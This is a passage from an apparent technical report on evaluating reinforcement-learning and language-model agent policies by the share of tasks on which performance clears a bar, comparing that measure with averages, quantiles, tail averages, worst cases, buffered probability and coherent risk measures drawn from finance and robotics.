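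These tests must also distinguish differences between tasks from differences between rollouts of the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes differences between attempts to chance events during execution, ambiguity in the request and variation in the agent's behaviour. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the simulated customer's first message is fixed, but later replies vary between attempts. Their J therefore averages over the different ways the same conversation might go. An agent that fails with one kind of customer and succeeds with another could look like X, but it would look like Y if each kind of customer were a separate task.

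### Performance profiles

The performance profiles used by Agarwal and colleagues, which are based on an idea from the benchmarking of optimisation software, come in two versions that differ in a similar way. Their plots for Atari games show run-level profiles, which pool the scores of all runs on all games and give the share of scores that exceed a given level. With M tasks and N runs on each, the average-level profile first takes the mean of the N scores on each task, then gives the share of the M tasks whose mean exceeds that level.

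Each of these training runs produces a new policy. On one set of 26 Atari games, a run's score was the policy's average return over 100 episodes after training. The profiles therefore describe a training algorithm, including the randomness in its training, whereas S(B) describes one finished policy. If the runs are instead rollouts of a single policy, the run-level profile estimates the rollout-level probability and the average-level profile estimates S(B), except for how scores exactly at the bar are counted.

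Agarwal and colleagues recommend the run-level version because it is unbiased, it usually varies less between experiments, and a single outlier can change it by no more than 1/(MN). The average-level version is biased when N is small, because the mean of a few runs is a noisy estimate of the true mean.

The bias can be large. Policy X has J = 0.5 on every task, so S(0.4) is 1. With three rollouts per task, its observed success rate reaches 0.4 only if at least two succeed, which happens on half the tasks, so the estimate of S(0.4) would be about 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.87 with 20 rollouts per task and to 0.98 with 100.

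The run-level profile avoids this problem, but it is identical for X and Y, so it can't replace S(B). A user who needs the share of tasks has to run more rollouts or correct for the noise.

### The task distribution is part of the measure

S(B) has no value until someone has specified D, at least by deciding where the test tasks come from. Suppose a policy reaches the bar on 98% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If w is the share of easy tasks in D, then

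S(B) = 0.98w + 0.40(1 − w)

A more careful policy reaches the same bar on 90% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones.

| Easy tasks in D | S(B), first policy | S(B), careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The first policy's share falls by 40 points between the rows and the ranking reverses, even though neither policy changes. The two shares are equal when five sixths of the tasks are easy. If a tester reports the share for each class separately, users can apply their own weights. This works only if the tasks within each class resemble the ones those users will meet.

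In the tests by Li and colleagues, about a fifth of the tasks come from each of five kinds of business, but few companies have that mix of work. Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher overall success rate than GPT-5.4, 66.50% against 65.36%, but on travel bookings it succeeded in 49.95% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 68.12%. If 60% of a company's tasks were bookings and 40% were retail, the average success rate would be about 62% for Claude Opus 5 and 71% for GPT-5.4. These figures are average success rates, not shares of tasks above a threshold, but changing the task weights affects both in the same way.

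The people who build a test decide which tasks can appear in it. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was correct. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals, and their simulated customer is always cooperative and is not meant to misremember facts or change its mind. These choices make the scoring reliable, but they also leave out some of the difficult conversations that a real service desk has every day, so S(B) on these tasks could be well above its value in use. A tester who wanted a high score could go further and choose tasks that the policy handles well.

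Some test families have no probabilities attached to their tasks. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) start from a base task and repeatedly apply a rule that turns each task into the next. In one example, a car must drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle, and both the start and the goal move one unit to the left in each new task. The agents learn from a few tasks in the sequence and then face new ones. The percentage of new tasks that an agent solves is a share in the sense of S(B) only if someone assigns weights to the tasks, and it may well depend on how far along the sequence the testers go.

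### Operational design domains and tests under perturbation

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The domain limits which tasks D may include but doesn't give their probabilities, and S(B) depends on both. Two cities could lie entirely within the same domain, yet S(B) could be 0.99 in the first and 0.80 in the second because it rains more in the second.

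*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the range of disturbances under which a policy has passed a test. Its method is for buyers who can run a policy but can't inspect it, such as a telecoms company that receives control software from a supplier. The method counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on total safety cost. The policy first runs without disturbances, then with noise added to its observations, its actions or both. Other tests change the mass and friction of the simulated robot, delay its actions or rearrange its surroundings.

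Each combination of settings gets 10,000 episodes. The policy passes if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is at most 5%, and a correction for multiple tests keeps the overall confidence for a grid of settings at 90%. In this report's terms, each combination is a task, J is the probability of an episode without failure, and the bar is 0.95.

GS and colleagues trained 12 policies, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated environments. Only two passed when tested without disturbances, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that penalises unsafe behaviour during training. In the car environment, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 4.6% of episodes without noise and in 4.4% with the strongest random noise on its actions. But the weaker of two levels of Gaussian noise on its observations raised its failure rate to 74%.

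A map of passes and failures makes the boundary of the domain look clearer than it is. The car policy failed the test without noise, with an upper limit of 5.10%, but passed with moderate and strong noise on its actions, with limits of 4.93% and 4.84%. Noise is unlikely to have made the car safer. The observed failure rates are close to the cut-off, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

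This policy passed in two of the nine combinations of Gaussian noise. Its S(0.95) would be two ninths only if all nine combinations were equally likely in use, which GS and colleagues do not claim. A buyer with nearly noise-free sensors needs to weight the combinations differently from one with poor sensors. The results also come from one training run per method, so they apply to these particular policies and are weak evidence of how the methods usually perform.

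### When the tasks come from elsewhere

Applying a result for D to another distribution requires an additional assumption about how the two are related. For example, a policy with S(B) = 0.99 in one country's warehouses could have S(B) = 0 in another's if all the floors there were of a type never used in the first country.

Suppose a fraction v of the new tasks come from an unknown source and the rest still come from D. The new share is then at least (1 − v) S(B) and at most (1 − v) S(B) + v. With S(B) = 0.95 and v = 0.1, it lies between 0.855 and 0.955. The value of v has to come from knowledge of the deployment, not from the test data.

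Another option is to check for harmful distribution shift after deployment, as Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) do in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They train a policy on a sample of environments and calculate an upper limit on its average loss over the distribution that the sample came from. The robot then records its loss in each new environment. If the average is too far above the limit to be plausibly due to chance, the detector reports that the new environments come from a different distribution. It can also report that there has been no harmful shift, or give no verdict.

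Because the detector uses only performance measurements, it ignores changes that don't affect performance. If a drone flies equally well in any light, the detector should not raise an alarm when the lighting changes, but it should when more obstacles make the drone fly worse. Farid and colleagues tested the method on a drone in varying wind and clutter and on a robot arm grasping unfamiliar objects, and report that it could detect harmful shifts within a handful of trials. The robot has to perform badly in those trials before the detector can respond, so the method is less useful where a single failure is serious.

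They define a harmful shift as a rise in the average cost, so their detector can miss a fall in S(B). Suppose a policy has J = 0.8 on every task in D, but in a new region it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The average is still 0.8, so this is not a harmful shift under their definition, even though S(0.7) has dropped from 1 to 0.8.

A user who cares about the bar could count tasks instead. If at least 95% of tasks from D reach the bar, the chance that three or more of the next five tasks from D fall below it is at most about 0.1%, so three such tasks would be strong evidence that the distribution has changed. The user would have to run enough rollouts on each new task to know whether J is below the bar, whereas the detector of Farid and colleagues needs only one run in each environment.

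## The case for a bar instead of an average

A firm that buys one warehouse robot will probably install it on one floor and leave it there for years. The average return over all possible floors may not match the performance on any of them, and the firm gains nothing from parcels that the same policy would have delivered somewhere else. The argument for S(B) starts from situations like this one, and it has four premises:

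1. A deployment meets one task, or a few, and stays there.
2. Below some level of performance, the policy is not acceptable on that task.
3. A surplus on one task does not make good a shortfall on another.
4. Which side of the bar a task falls on matters far more than by how much.

If all four are true, a buyer who doesn't yet know the task should want S(B), the probability that the policy will be acceptable on that task, to be as high as possible.

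Utility theory makes the argument exact. A utility function u gives a value to each outcome, and someone whose choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms picks the option with the highest expected utility. The premises describe a utility of 1 when J is at least B and 0 when it is lower, so

E[u(J)] = 1 × Pr[J ≥ B] + 0 × Pr[J < B] = S(B)

The values 1 and 0 are a convention. If an acceptable task is worth a and an unacceptable one is worth b, the expected utility is b + (a − b) S(B), which ranks policies in the same order as S(B) whenever a is greater than b.

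Average return is also an expected utility, with u(J) = J. Under that function, going from 20 parcels a shift to 30 is worth as much as going from 65 to 75, even if the robot pays for itself only at 70. Choosing between the two measures therefore means choosing the shape of u. Both measures apply u to the mean over rollouts, so under either one, good shifts can make up for bad ones on the same floor.

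### Deployments that move on

Unlike the robot, which stays on one task, a language-model agent in an office may get a new request every few minutes. Over a month, the company sees something close to the agent's average performance on its own requests. The share of requests on which the agent reaches a bar is therefore less useful to that company, unless failure on certain kinds of request is unacceptable.

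The argument still works if each company counts as one task. J is then the agent's mean success rate on that company's mix of requests, and S(B) is the share of companies it serves well enough. To estimate this share, the seller has to test the agent on many companies' mixes, which takes much more work than testing it on many requests.

The operator may also be able to replace the robot on floors where it does badly. Suppose porters can do the same work at a value equal to 70 parcels a shift, and they take over on any floor where the robot delivers less. The first warehouse policy, which delivers 120, 90 and 30 parcels, is then worth 120, 90 and 70, or about 93 on average. The cautious policy, which delivers 84, 80 and 76, is still worth 80. The first policy is therefore better, even though the two have the same average return without porters and the first reaches a bar of 70 on only two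 thirds of the floors. With porters available, any floor where the robot falls short of 70 is worth 70, however badly the robot does, and a very good floor still counts in full.

The best reply is that a failed trial also does harm. In this example, the first policy stays ahead as long as the harm from the failure at Old Mill, averaged over the whole deployment, is equivalent to losing fewer than 40 parcels a shift. A few bad shifts at the start of a five-year deployment do far less harm than that, but an injury on the first day or a control system that takes a year to remove could easily do more. The reply therefore succeeds when the buyer can't try the policy on site first, or can't undo the damage if it fails.

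### One owner, many sites

For many fleet owners, a surplus on one floor can make up for a shortfall on another. Suppose a firm needs an average of 70 parcels a shift across all its floors to cover the total cost of its robots, and its floors are independent draws from the three equally likely kinds. The first policy has a 67% chance of meeting this target if the firm has one floor, about 79% if it has ten and more than 99% if it has a hundred. About a third of the floors still lose money, but the others cover the losses.

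If the firm needed 85 parcels, the probability of reaching that target would again be 67% with one floor, but only about 9% with a hundred. The average return is 80, so a large enough fleet will almost certainly reach any target below 80 and miss any target above it. The average is the right measure for this owner because S(70) and S(85) are both two thirds and don't show this difference.

*Generalized Safety First and a New Twist on Portfolio Performance* describes a rule for investors that minimises an upper bound on the probability of a shortfall in a single draw. The same choice also makes the probability of a shortfall in the long-run average shrink as fast as possible as the number of draws grows. An owner with a moderate number of sites could use this rule, since the probability that the fleet as a whole falls short is still too large to ignore.

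Common ownership alone doesn't justify using the average. A health service that uses one policy in 50 hospitals is a single owner, but patients at a hospital where the policy performs badly get no benefit from its performance at the other 49. The case for a bar holds when different people bear the losses or when benefits can't move between sites, but not when the only thing at stake is money in one account.

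### Shortfalls of different sizes

One meaning of "risk" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, such as the number of deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of reactor safety. R(B) includes the probability but not the severity, so it is the wrong measure when harm keeps growing below the bar. If J falls because a robot hits people, a floor with ten collisions a month is much worse than a floor with one, even if both are below the bar.

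Research on investment offers a reply. In *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, Jansen et al. (2000) suggest that when low returns would leave an investor with too little to live on, it may be better to treat all returns below this survival threshold as equally risky than to measure risk by squared returns. This reasoning works when everything below the bar leads to the same result, such as a cancelled contract or a refused licence, but not for collisions, which vary in severity.

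A milder objection is that few requirements are perfectly sharp. A robot that delivers 69 parcels is hardly worse than one that delivers 70. Suppose utility is 0 below a level L, 1 at or above a higher level H, and rises in any way between them. Then

S(H) ≤ E[u(J)] ≤ S(L)

The difference between the two limits is the share of tasks whose performance is in the grey zone from L to H. Under the first warehouse policy, no floor's performance is between 40 and 85 parcels, so the expected utility is exactly two thirds for any grey zone within that range. In the corridor example, with a grey zone from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected utility is between 0.56 and 0.74 for the corridor policy and exactly 1 for the steady policy. A user can therefore choose the steady policy without deciding how utility rises within the zone. If many tasks are in the grey zone, the user needs a better description of u than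 a single bar.

### Roy's safety-first rule

A. D. Roy made a similar argument for investors in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952), published a few months after Harry Markowitz's much better-known paper on choosing investments. Romero Moreno compares the two in *La teoría moderna del portafolio* (2010). Markowitz's investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, while Roy's wants above all to avoid a disaster. Bruno de Finetti had posed a related problem in 1940 for an insurer, which must avoid losses large enough to put it out of business and can pass some of its risk to reinsurers.

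Roy assumed that the investor knows only the means, variances and covariances of the returns. This isn't enough to calculate the probability of a disaster, so he minimised an upper limit on it. Chebyshev's inequality gives such a limit. If J has mean μ and standard deviation σ across tasks, and μ is above the bar, then

R(B) ≤ σ² / (μ − B)²

Minimising the right-hand side is the same as maximising (μ − B)/σ, so the rule favours policies whose average is many standard deviations above the bar.

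Both warehouse policies have a mean of 80 parcels, but the standard deviation is 37.4 for the first and 3.3 for the cautious one. At a bar of 70, the ratio of the gap between mean and bar to the standard deviation is 0.27 for the first policy and 3.1 for the cautious one, so the cautious policy is the better choice under Roy's rule. The upper limit on its risk of falling below the bar is 11%, although its true risk is 0. For the first policy, the limit is above 100%, so it is useless as an estimate of the true risk, which is one third.

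The rule can also choose the wrong policy, because a very good task raises the standard deviation as much as a very bad one. A policy that delivers 72, 72 and 150 parcels always reaches the bar of 70, but its ratio is 0.76. Another delivers 69, 90 and 90 and misses the bar on a third of the floors, but Roy's rule would choose it because its ratio is 1.31. Someone who knows J for each test task doesn't need the rule, because they can count the tasks on which the policy falls short.

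Roy's investor fits the four premises well. He makes a single draw from the possible returns, and a good return that he might have had in another year can't make up for a bad one. Citing Roy, Arzac (1974) explains in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that falling below the survival level forces the investor to change his usual consumption or operations drastically, as in a bankruptcy. A small business with one robot could be in this position, but a company with 300 warehouses usually isn't.

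### Chance constraints

Roy's rule fixes the bar and minimises the risk. A chance constraint fixes the tolerated risk ε as well, and leaves the user free to pursue another aim, such as a high average:

maximise E[J], subject to R(B) ≤ ε

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed this approach in the late 1950s, at first with Gifford Symonds, to help firms plan under uncertainty. A plan that meets every requirement in every possible case may be too expensive or may not exist. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) describes a method for finding decision rules, which are similar to policies because they specify what to do as events unfold. The method first finds the best probability distributions for the decisions, then finds rules of a fixed form that come as close to them as possible.

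In a later paper, Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, show that under certain conditions a planner can replace such a problem with one that has no random elements. To satisfice is to settle for a result that is good enough. If J follows a bell curve across tasks, for instance, a risk of at most 5% at the bar is equivalent to

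μ − 1.645σ ≥ B

With a bar of 70 parcels and a standard deviation of 10, the average has to be at least 86.5. This assumes a bell curve, which would be a poor fit for a policy that does very well on some floors and very badly on others.

A chance constraint can give a different answer from Roy's aim of minimising the risk. At a bar of 0.5, the corridor policy falls short on 35% of tasks and the steady policy on none, so a user who follows Roy picks the steady policy. A chance constraint with a tolerated risk of 40% allows both policies, and the user picks the corridor policy for its higher average, 0.615 against 0.60. If the tolerated risk is 30%, only the steady policy is allowed.

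Arzac objects to fixing the tolerated risk, ε, in advance. If ε is 5%, a policy that falls short on 5.1% of tasks is unacceptable however high its average is, while a policy with a risk of 4.9% and a mediocre average is acceptable. No utility function can produce this pattern of choices, because it violates the axioms of continuity and independence. Supporters of chance constraints admit that the choice of ε may depend on how much it lowers average performance. Arzac advises finding the best solution for every value of ε before choosing one.

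A fixed ε can also select an option that is worse than a coin toss between two others. In Arzac's example, three investment portfolios have ruin probabilities of 35%, 55% and 75%, with expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor who tolerates a 60% chance of ruin would choose the middle one. Tossing a fair coin between the other two also gives a 55% chance of ruin, but the expected wealth is about 1.005. A user could likewise choose between policies at random before installing one.

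An investor who cares only about the average and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must have a utility function that rises in a straight line with a jump at the survival level. Arzac takes this result from Markowitz. For policies, it means ranking them by

E[J] − c R(B)

where c is the extra loss from being below the bar at all. This suits a fleet owner who keeps the total profit but pays a fixed penalty for every site below a contracted level. At a bar of 0.5, the steady policy scores higher than the corridor policy if c is more than about 0.04, so a penalty equivalent to four percentage points of success probability is enough to reverse the ranking by average return.

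### When the bar is uncertain

A user may not know exactly where the bar is. The customer might not yet have decided how many parcels to require, or the cost of a robot might depend on next year's wages. Suppose the user treats the bar as a random variable T, independent of J, and writes G(x) for the probability that T is at most x. On a task with performance J, the policy reaches the bar with probability G(J). Over all tasks,

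Pr[J ≥ T] = E[G(J)]

This is an expected utility, with G as the utility function. Castagnoli and LiCalzi, and later Bordley and LiCalzi, developed this idea into target-based decision theory. Conversely, any utility that never falls as J rises, and is scaled to run from 0 to 1, can be read as the probability of meeting an uncertain target, apart from technicalities about exact ties. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the probability of meeting that target.

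If T is certain to equal B, G jumps from 0 to 1 at B and the result is S(B). If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then G(J) = J and the result is the average return, which is also the area under the curve of S. S(B) and the average return are therefore special cases of the same formula.

| Where the bar may be | Utility of J | Corridor policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 |
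| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | Rises in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 | Rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Equal to J | 0.615 | 0.60 |

The first two rows are almost identical, so a user who is slightly unsure about the bar loses little here by fixing it in the middle of the range. It is hard to believe that anyone running a drone service would be unsure enough to spread the bar uniformly over the whole scale, but that may be reasonable for a researcher comparing general methods with no application in mind.

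Other measures also belong to this family. The mean of J^k, which testers of language-model agents report as pass^k, is the probability of reaching a bar set at the largest of k uniform draws. When J lies between 0 and 1, Arzac's function with a jump is a mixture in which the bar is exactly B with probability c/(1 + c) and is otherwise uniform from 0 to 1. A user who wants a clear requirement and some credit for higher performance can therefore choose a measure between the average and the share.

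The formula depends on the bar being independent of the task. Suppose a busy warehouse needs 100 parcels and gets 110, and a quiet one needs 50 and gets 60. The policy meets both requirements. But if the user draws the requirement at random, regardless of the warehouse, the quiet one fails half the time and the formula gives 75%. When requirements differ between known sites, it is better to subtract each site's requirement from its J and count the sites where the difference is at least 0.

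### Evidence that averages hide weak tasks

Training on the average can make a policy worse on rare tasks. In the drone example from Schnitzer and colleagues, suppose that 90% of days have light wind and 10% have strong wind. Suppose also that the short route succeeds on 99% of flights in light wind and 30% in strong wind, while the detour succeeds on 92% in either. The short route then averages 92.1% and the detour 92.0%. Training only to maximize the average would favor the short route, even though 70% of its flights would fail in strong wind. When 10% of tasks are hard, a one-point gain in success on the easy tasks offsets a nine-point loss on the hard ones.

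Schnitzer and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a policy trained for average performance may underperform on difficult tasks. Researchers in robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains policies to cope with difficult as well as typical tasks, have addressed this problem by changing the training objective. Collins and colleagues contributed to research on worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives in 2020, and Greenberg and colleagues trained for mean performance on a fixed share of tasks, those where the policy does worst. Neither objective needs a bar, but both are meant to prevent a surplus on easy tasks from making up for failure on hard ones.

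Recent tests of language-model agents show how much an average can leave out. In the office tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If these figures are accurate, the share of tasks where its success rate is at least 90% lies between about 45% and 69%. Both limits come from the same extreme case, an agent that always succeeds on about 45% of tasks, succeeds about 90% of the time on another 24%, and never succeeds on the remaining 31%. The share is 69% if the middle group just reaches 90% and 45% if it falls just short.

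Claude Opus 5's success rate was below 90% on between 31% and 55% of the tasks. An agent that was below 90% on every task could also average 66.5%. For Kimi-K3, which had a much lower pass^20, the same calculation gives a share between 11% and 62%. That range is too wide to be much use, and narrowing it would require the success rate on each task.

An average success rate can overstate how many tasks would pass after a few retries. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 19.3% of single attempts passed, but only 24 of the 87 tasks, or 28%, passed at least once in five attempts. If every task had the same 19.3% success rate, 66% of tasks would have passed at least once.

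But in this test the average was fairly close to the share of tasks that cleared the bar. The policy succeeded at least once on 28% of tasks and every time on 14%, and the average lay between them. If a policy always succeeds on some tasks and never succeeds on the others, the average equals S(B) for every bar above 0. The user still has to look at the individual tasks to find out which ones the policy fails.

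The difference is larger for the simulated car that GS and colleagues tested. With the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, the car failed 4.6% of the time without noise and 74% of the time with noisy observations. If one buyer in 20 had sensors that noisy and the rest had noise-free ones, the average success rate over buyers would be about 92%, but the cars with noisy sensors would still fail about three times out of four.

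## Comparison with quantiles, tail averages and worst cases

A buyer who thinks the average hides too many failures has other options besides a bar. To compare them, take 100 equally likely tasks, let J be a probability of success, and set the bar at 0.9. Three policies differ mainly on their worst tasks:

| Policy | Most tasks | Worst tasks |
|---|---|---|
| C | 95 at 0.95 | 5 at 0.85 |
| D | 95 at 0.95 | 5 at 0 |
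| E | 94 at 0.95 | 6 at 0.89 |

C and D fall below the threshold on 5% of tasks and E on 6%, so S(0.9) is 95% for C and D and 94% for E.

### Quantiles

S(B) takes a level of performance and gives a share of tasks. A quantile takes a share and gives a level. The ε-quantile of J is

q(ε) = the highest level x for which Pr[J < x] ≤ ε

The ε-quantile is the level that the policy reaches on all but the worst ε of tasks. People in finance call the same quantity, applied to losses, value at risk (VaR). Under C and D, no more than five tasks fall below any level up to 0.95, so the 5% quantile is 0.95 for both. Under E, six tasks fall below any level above 0.89, one more than 5% allows, so its 5% quantile is 0.89.

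Requiring S(B) to be at least 1 − ε is the same as requiring q(ε) to be at least B. If S(B) is at least 1 − ε, then at most a share ε of tasks fall below B. Since q(ε) is the highest level with this property, it is at least B. Conversely, if q(ε) is at least B, every task below B is also below q(ε), so at most a share ε of tasks fall below B. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses the same equivalence for limits on a robot's cost in single rollouts.

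The equivalence depends on how the quantile definition treats ties. Many textbooks define the 5% quantile as the lowest level x such that at least 5% of tasks score x or less. That definition gives 0.85 for C and 0 for D, so both would fail a requirement of 0.9 even though exactly 95% of their tasks reach it. The two definitions give different values only when the curve of S has a flat stretch at exactly 1 − ε, as it does here.

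Papers also label VaR differently. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, use the share of outcomes beyond it, while Vincent and colleagues use the share up to it, so 0.05 in one paper corresponds to 0.95 in the other.

S(B) and the quantile always agree on whether a policy passes, but they can rank policies differently. If a better version of C scored 0.99 on its 95 good tasks, its 5% quantile would rise from 0.95 to 0.99, but S(0.9) would stay at 95%. A seller needs the quantile to advertise a level that the robot reaches on 95% of floors, while a buyer who already knows what level they require needs S(B).

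### Tail averages

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases. They find it strange that risk managers ask for this so often, and they propose using the expected loss in those cases instead. This is the tail average, also called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). On 100 tasks, the worst-5% average is the mean of the five lowest values of J, which is 0.85 for C, 0 for D and 0.89 for E.

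A simpler definition, the mean of all tasks at or below the quantile, goes wrong when tasks tie. The 5% quantile of D is 0.95, and all 100 tasks are at or below 0.95, so the mean of those tasks is just D's average return, 0.9025. Acerbi and Tasche subtract the excess tasks. Written for performance instead of losses, with q short for q(ε), their formula is

tail average = (1/ε) × (E[J, counting only tasks with J ≤ q] − q × (Pr[J ≤ q] − ε))

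For D this is (0.9025 − 0.95 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 0, as it should be.

They also show that the tail average equals the mean of q(p) over all shares p from 0 to ε. Since q never falls as the share grows, the tail average can't exceed q(ε). A worst-5% average of at least 0.9 therefore guarantees that the policy reaches 0.9 on at least 95% of tasks. The converse is false. For example, C reaches 0.9 on 95% of tasks, but its worst-5% average is 0.85.

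When ε = 1, the tail average is the average return. Greenberg and colleagues train policies to maximise a tail average over tasks, but a user can certify a different quantity from the one maximised in training. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues bounds S(B) whether the training objective was the average, a tail average or the worst case.

### The worst case and the gap below it

The worst case is the lowest J on any task the distribution can produce, which is 0.85 for C, 0 for D and 0.89 for E. It depends only on which tasks are possible, not on how likely they are. Using it makes sense if an opponent chooses the task, or if a single bad site would be intolerable. Majumdar and Pavone accept worst-case assessments for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a planned path, but warn that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

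With a wide task distribution, the worst case may also be useless for comparing policies. If one corridor in a million is completely blocked, every policy has a worst case of 0. The worst case is hard to estimate by testing too, because the lowest performance in a sample gives only an upper bound on it.

A contributor to an online research forum has argued that computer scientists neglect "quantile-case" performance, which lies between the average case and the worst case. Engineers who run websites routinely measure it, for instance as the time within which 99% of requests get an answer, but theorists rarely derive it for an algorithm. The contributor makes an exception for "probably approximately correct" learning theory, which guarantees that the error is small with high probability.

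The history of the statistics supports this view. Vincent and colleagues use a bound on quantiles from 1945, and they say that applying it to policy performance was new in 2024. The 2026 method of Schnitzer and colleagues also helps to fill the gap. But part of the neglect has a mathematical cause, since quantiles and threshold probabilities are hard to optimise. On 100 tasks, a small change to a policy usually leaves S(B) unchanged because no task crosses the threshold, so a training program has no information about which changes would improve the policy.

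### Buffered probability

Structural engineers have the same difficulty with the probability that a structure fails. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, propose a substitute that also accounts for how serious the failures are. *Buffered probability of exceedance* describes the general version as the probability of a tail whose average equals the threshold. For a policy, this tail is the group of tasks formed by starting with the worst and adding the next worst until the group's average performance rises to the threshold.

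For C, the five tasks at 0.85 and five more at 0.95 average exactly 0.9, so the buffered probability is 10%. For E it is 7.2%, counting a fraction of a task. For D, the five tasks at zero and 90 more at 0.95 average 0.9, so the buffered probability is 95%.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2019), in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging*, give an example with hurricanes. About 4% of hurricanes that reach land in the United States cause more than $50 billion in damage, so the ordinary probability of exceeding that threshold is about 4%. The buffered probability is 10%, because the worst 10% of these hurricanes cause $50 billion in damage on average.

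They also give a formula that is much easier to minimise. For performance, where lower is worse, it becomes

buffered probability = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of E[max(0, 1 + λ(B − J))]

except that the value is 0 if the worst case is exactly at the bar. For C, D and E, the best λ is 20. A task at 0.95 then counts as 0, a task at 0.89 as 1.2, a task at 0.85 as 2 and a task at 0 as 19. R(B) would count each of the last three as 1. Since every failing task counts as at least 1, the buffered probability is never lower than R(B).

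Requiring the buffered probability to be at most ε is equivalent to requiring the worst-ε average to be at least B, just as a limit on R(B) is equivalent to a limit on the quantile. However, the buffered probability is harder to explain. Someone who hears that D has a buffered probability of 95% might think that D nearly always fails, although it succeeds 95% of the time on 95 tasks out of 100.

### The size of a shortfall

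| Measure | What it tells the user | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(0.9) | Share of tasks on which the policy is good enough | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 5% quantile | Level reached on all but the worst 5% of tasks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Worst-5% average | Mean performance on the worst 5% of tasks | 0.85 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Worst case | Lowest performance on any task | 0.85 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Buffered probability at 0.9 | Share of worst tasks that averages 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 7.2% |
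| Average return | Mean performance on all tasks | 0.945 | 0.9025 | 0.946 |

S(0.9) is the same for C and D, although C is at least as good on every task and far better on five. It also ranks E below D because E has one extra task that misses the threshold by 0.01, even though D never succeeds on five tasks. The quantile has the same two flaws. Most users would rank E first, C a close second and D a distant third, and the average return gives this order.

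The average reflects D's failures here because all three policies do equally well on at least 94 tasks, so D has no higher scores elsewhere to offset them. If D scored 1 on the 95 tasks it does well on, its average would be 0.95, the highest of the three, but it would still score 0 on the other five, so its worst-5% average would still be 0.

D is better than E if the only consequence of each shortfall is one lost contract, because D then loses five and E loses six. But counting shortfalls doesn't measure their size. If J is the probability that a drone lands without hitting anyone, the difference between 0.89 and 0 matters far more than a sixth shortfall.

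### Coherence and two sites that each pass

Banks adopted VaR widely in the 1990s to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that such a measure should have, and call a measure with all four coherent. If ρ is the amount to set aside against an uncertain loss, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: a position that never loses less than another needs at least as much capital.
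- Translation invariance: a certain extra loss of $1,000 raises ρ by $1,000.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles ρ.
- Subadditivity: two positions together need no more capital than the sum of what they need separately.

VaR has the first three properties but can violate subadditivity. Suppose two independent sites each have a 4% chance of failing, and each failure costs $1 million. Each site's chance of a loss is below 5%, so its VaR at the 5% level is zero. The chance that at least one site fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is $1 million. The VaR of 100 such sites together is $7 million, although each site's VaR is still zero.

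The tail average doesn't have this problem. One site loses an average of $0.8 million in the worst 5% of cases, because it fails in four fifths of them. The pair loses an average of about $1.03 million in its worst 5% of cases, well below the $1.6 million sum of the two sites' separate averages.

Acerbi and Tasche explain that if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, the regulator wants to be sure that the whole bank does too. They refuse to call VaR a risk measure at all, and compare an incoherent measure of risk to an incoherent measure of temperature. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later replaced VaR with the tail average in its guidelines for market risk, in 2014.

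Coherence also matters when the task distribution is uncertain. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For the worst-5% average of J, the set contains every reweighting of D that makes no task more than 20 times as likely. A worst-5% average of 0.89 therefore means that E's average return stays at or above 0.89 under any of these reweightings. One of them could take S(0.9) from 94% to 0 by putting all the weight on five of E's six weak tasks.

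### A deposit for every robot

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should assess risk by similar rules. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit before anyone may deploy a robot. The deposit must cover what the robot might cost through crashes, repairs, fuel and delays, and the agency measures risk by the size of the deposit. Subadditivity means that two robots operating together need a deposit no larger than their separate deposits combined, because one robot can make up for a failure of the other.

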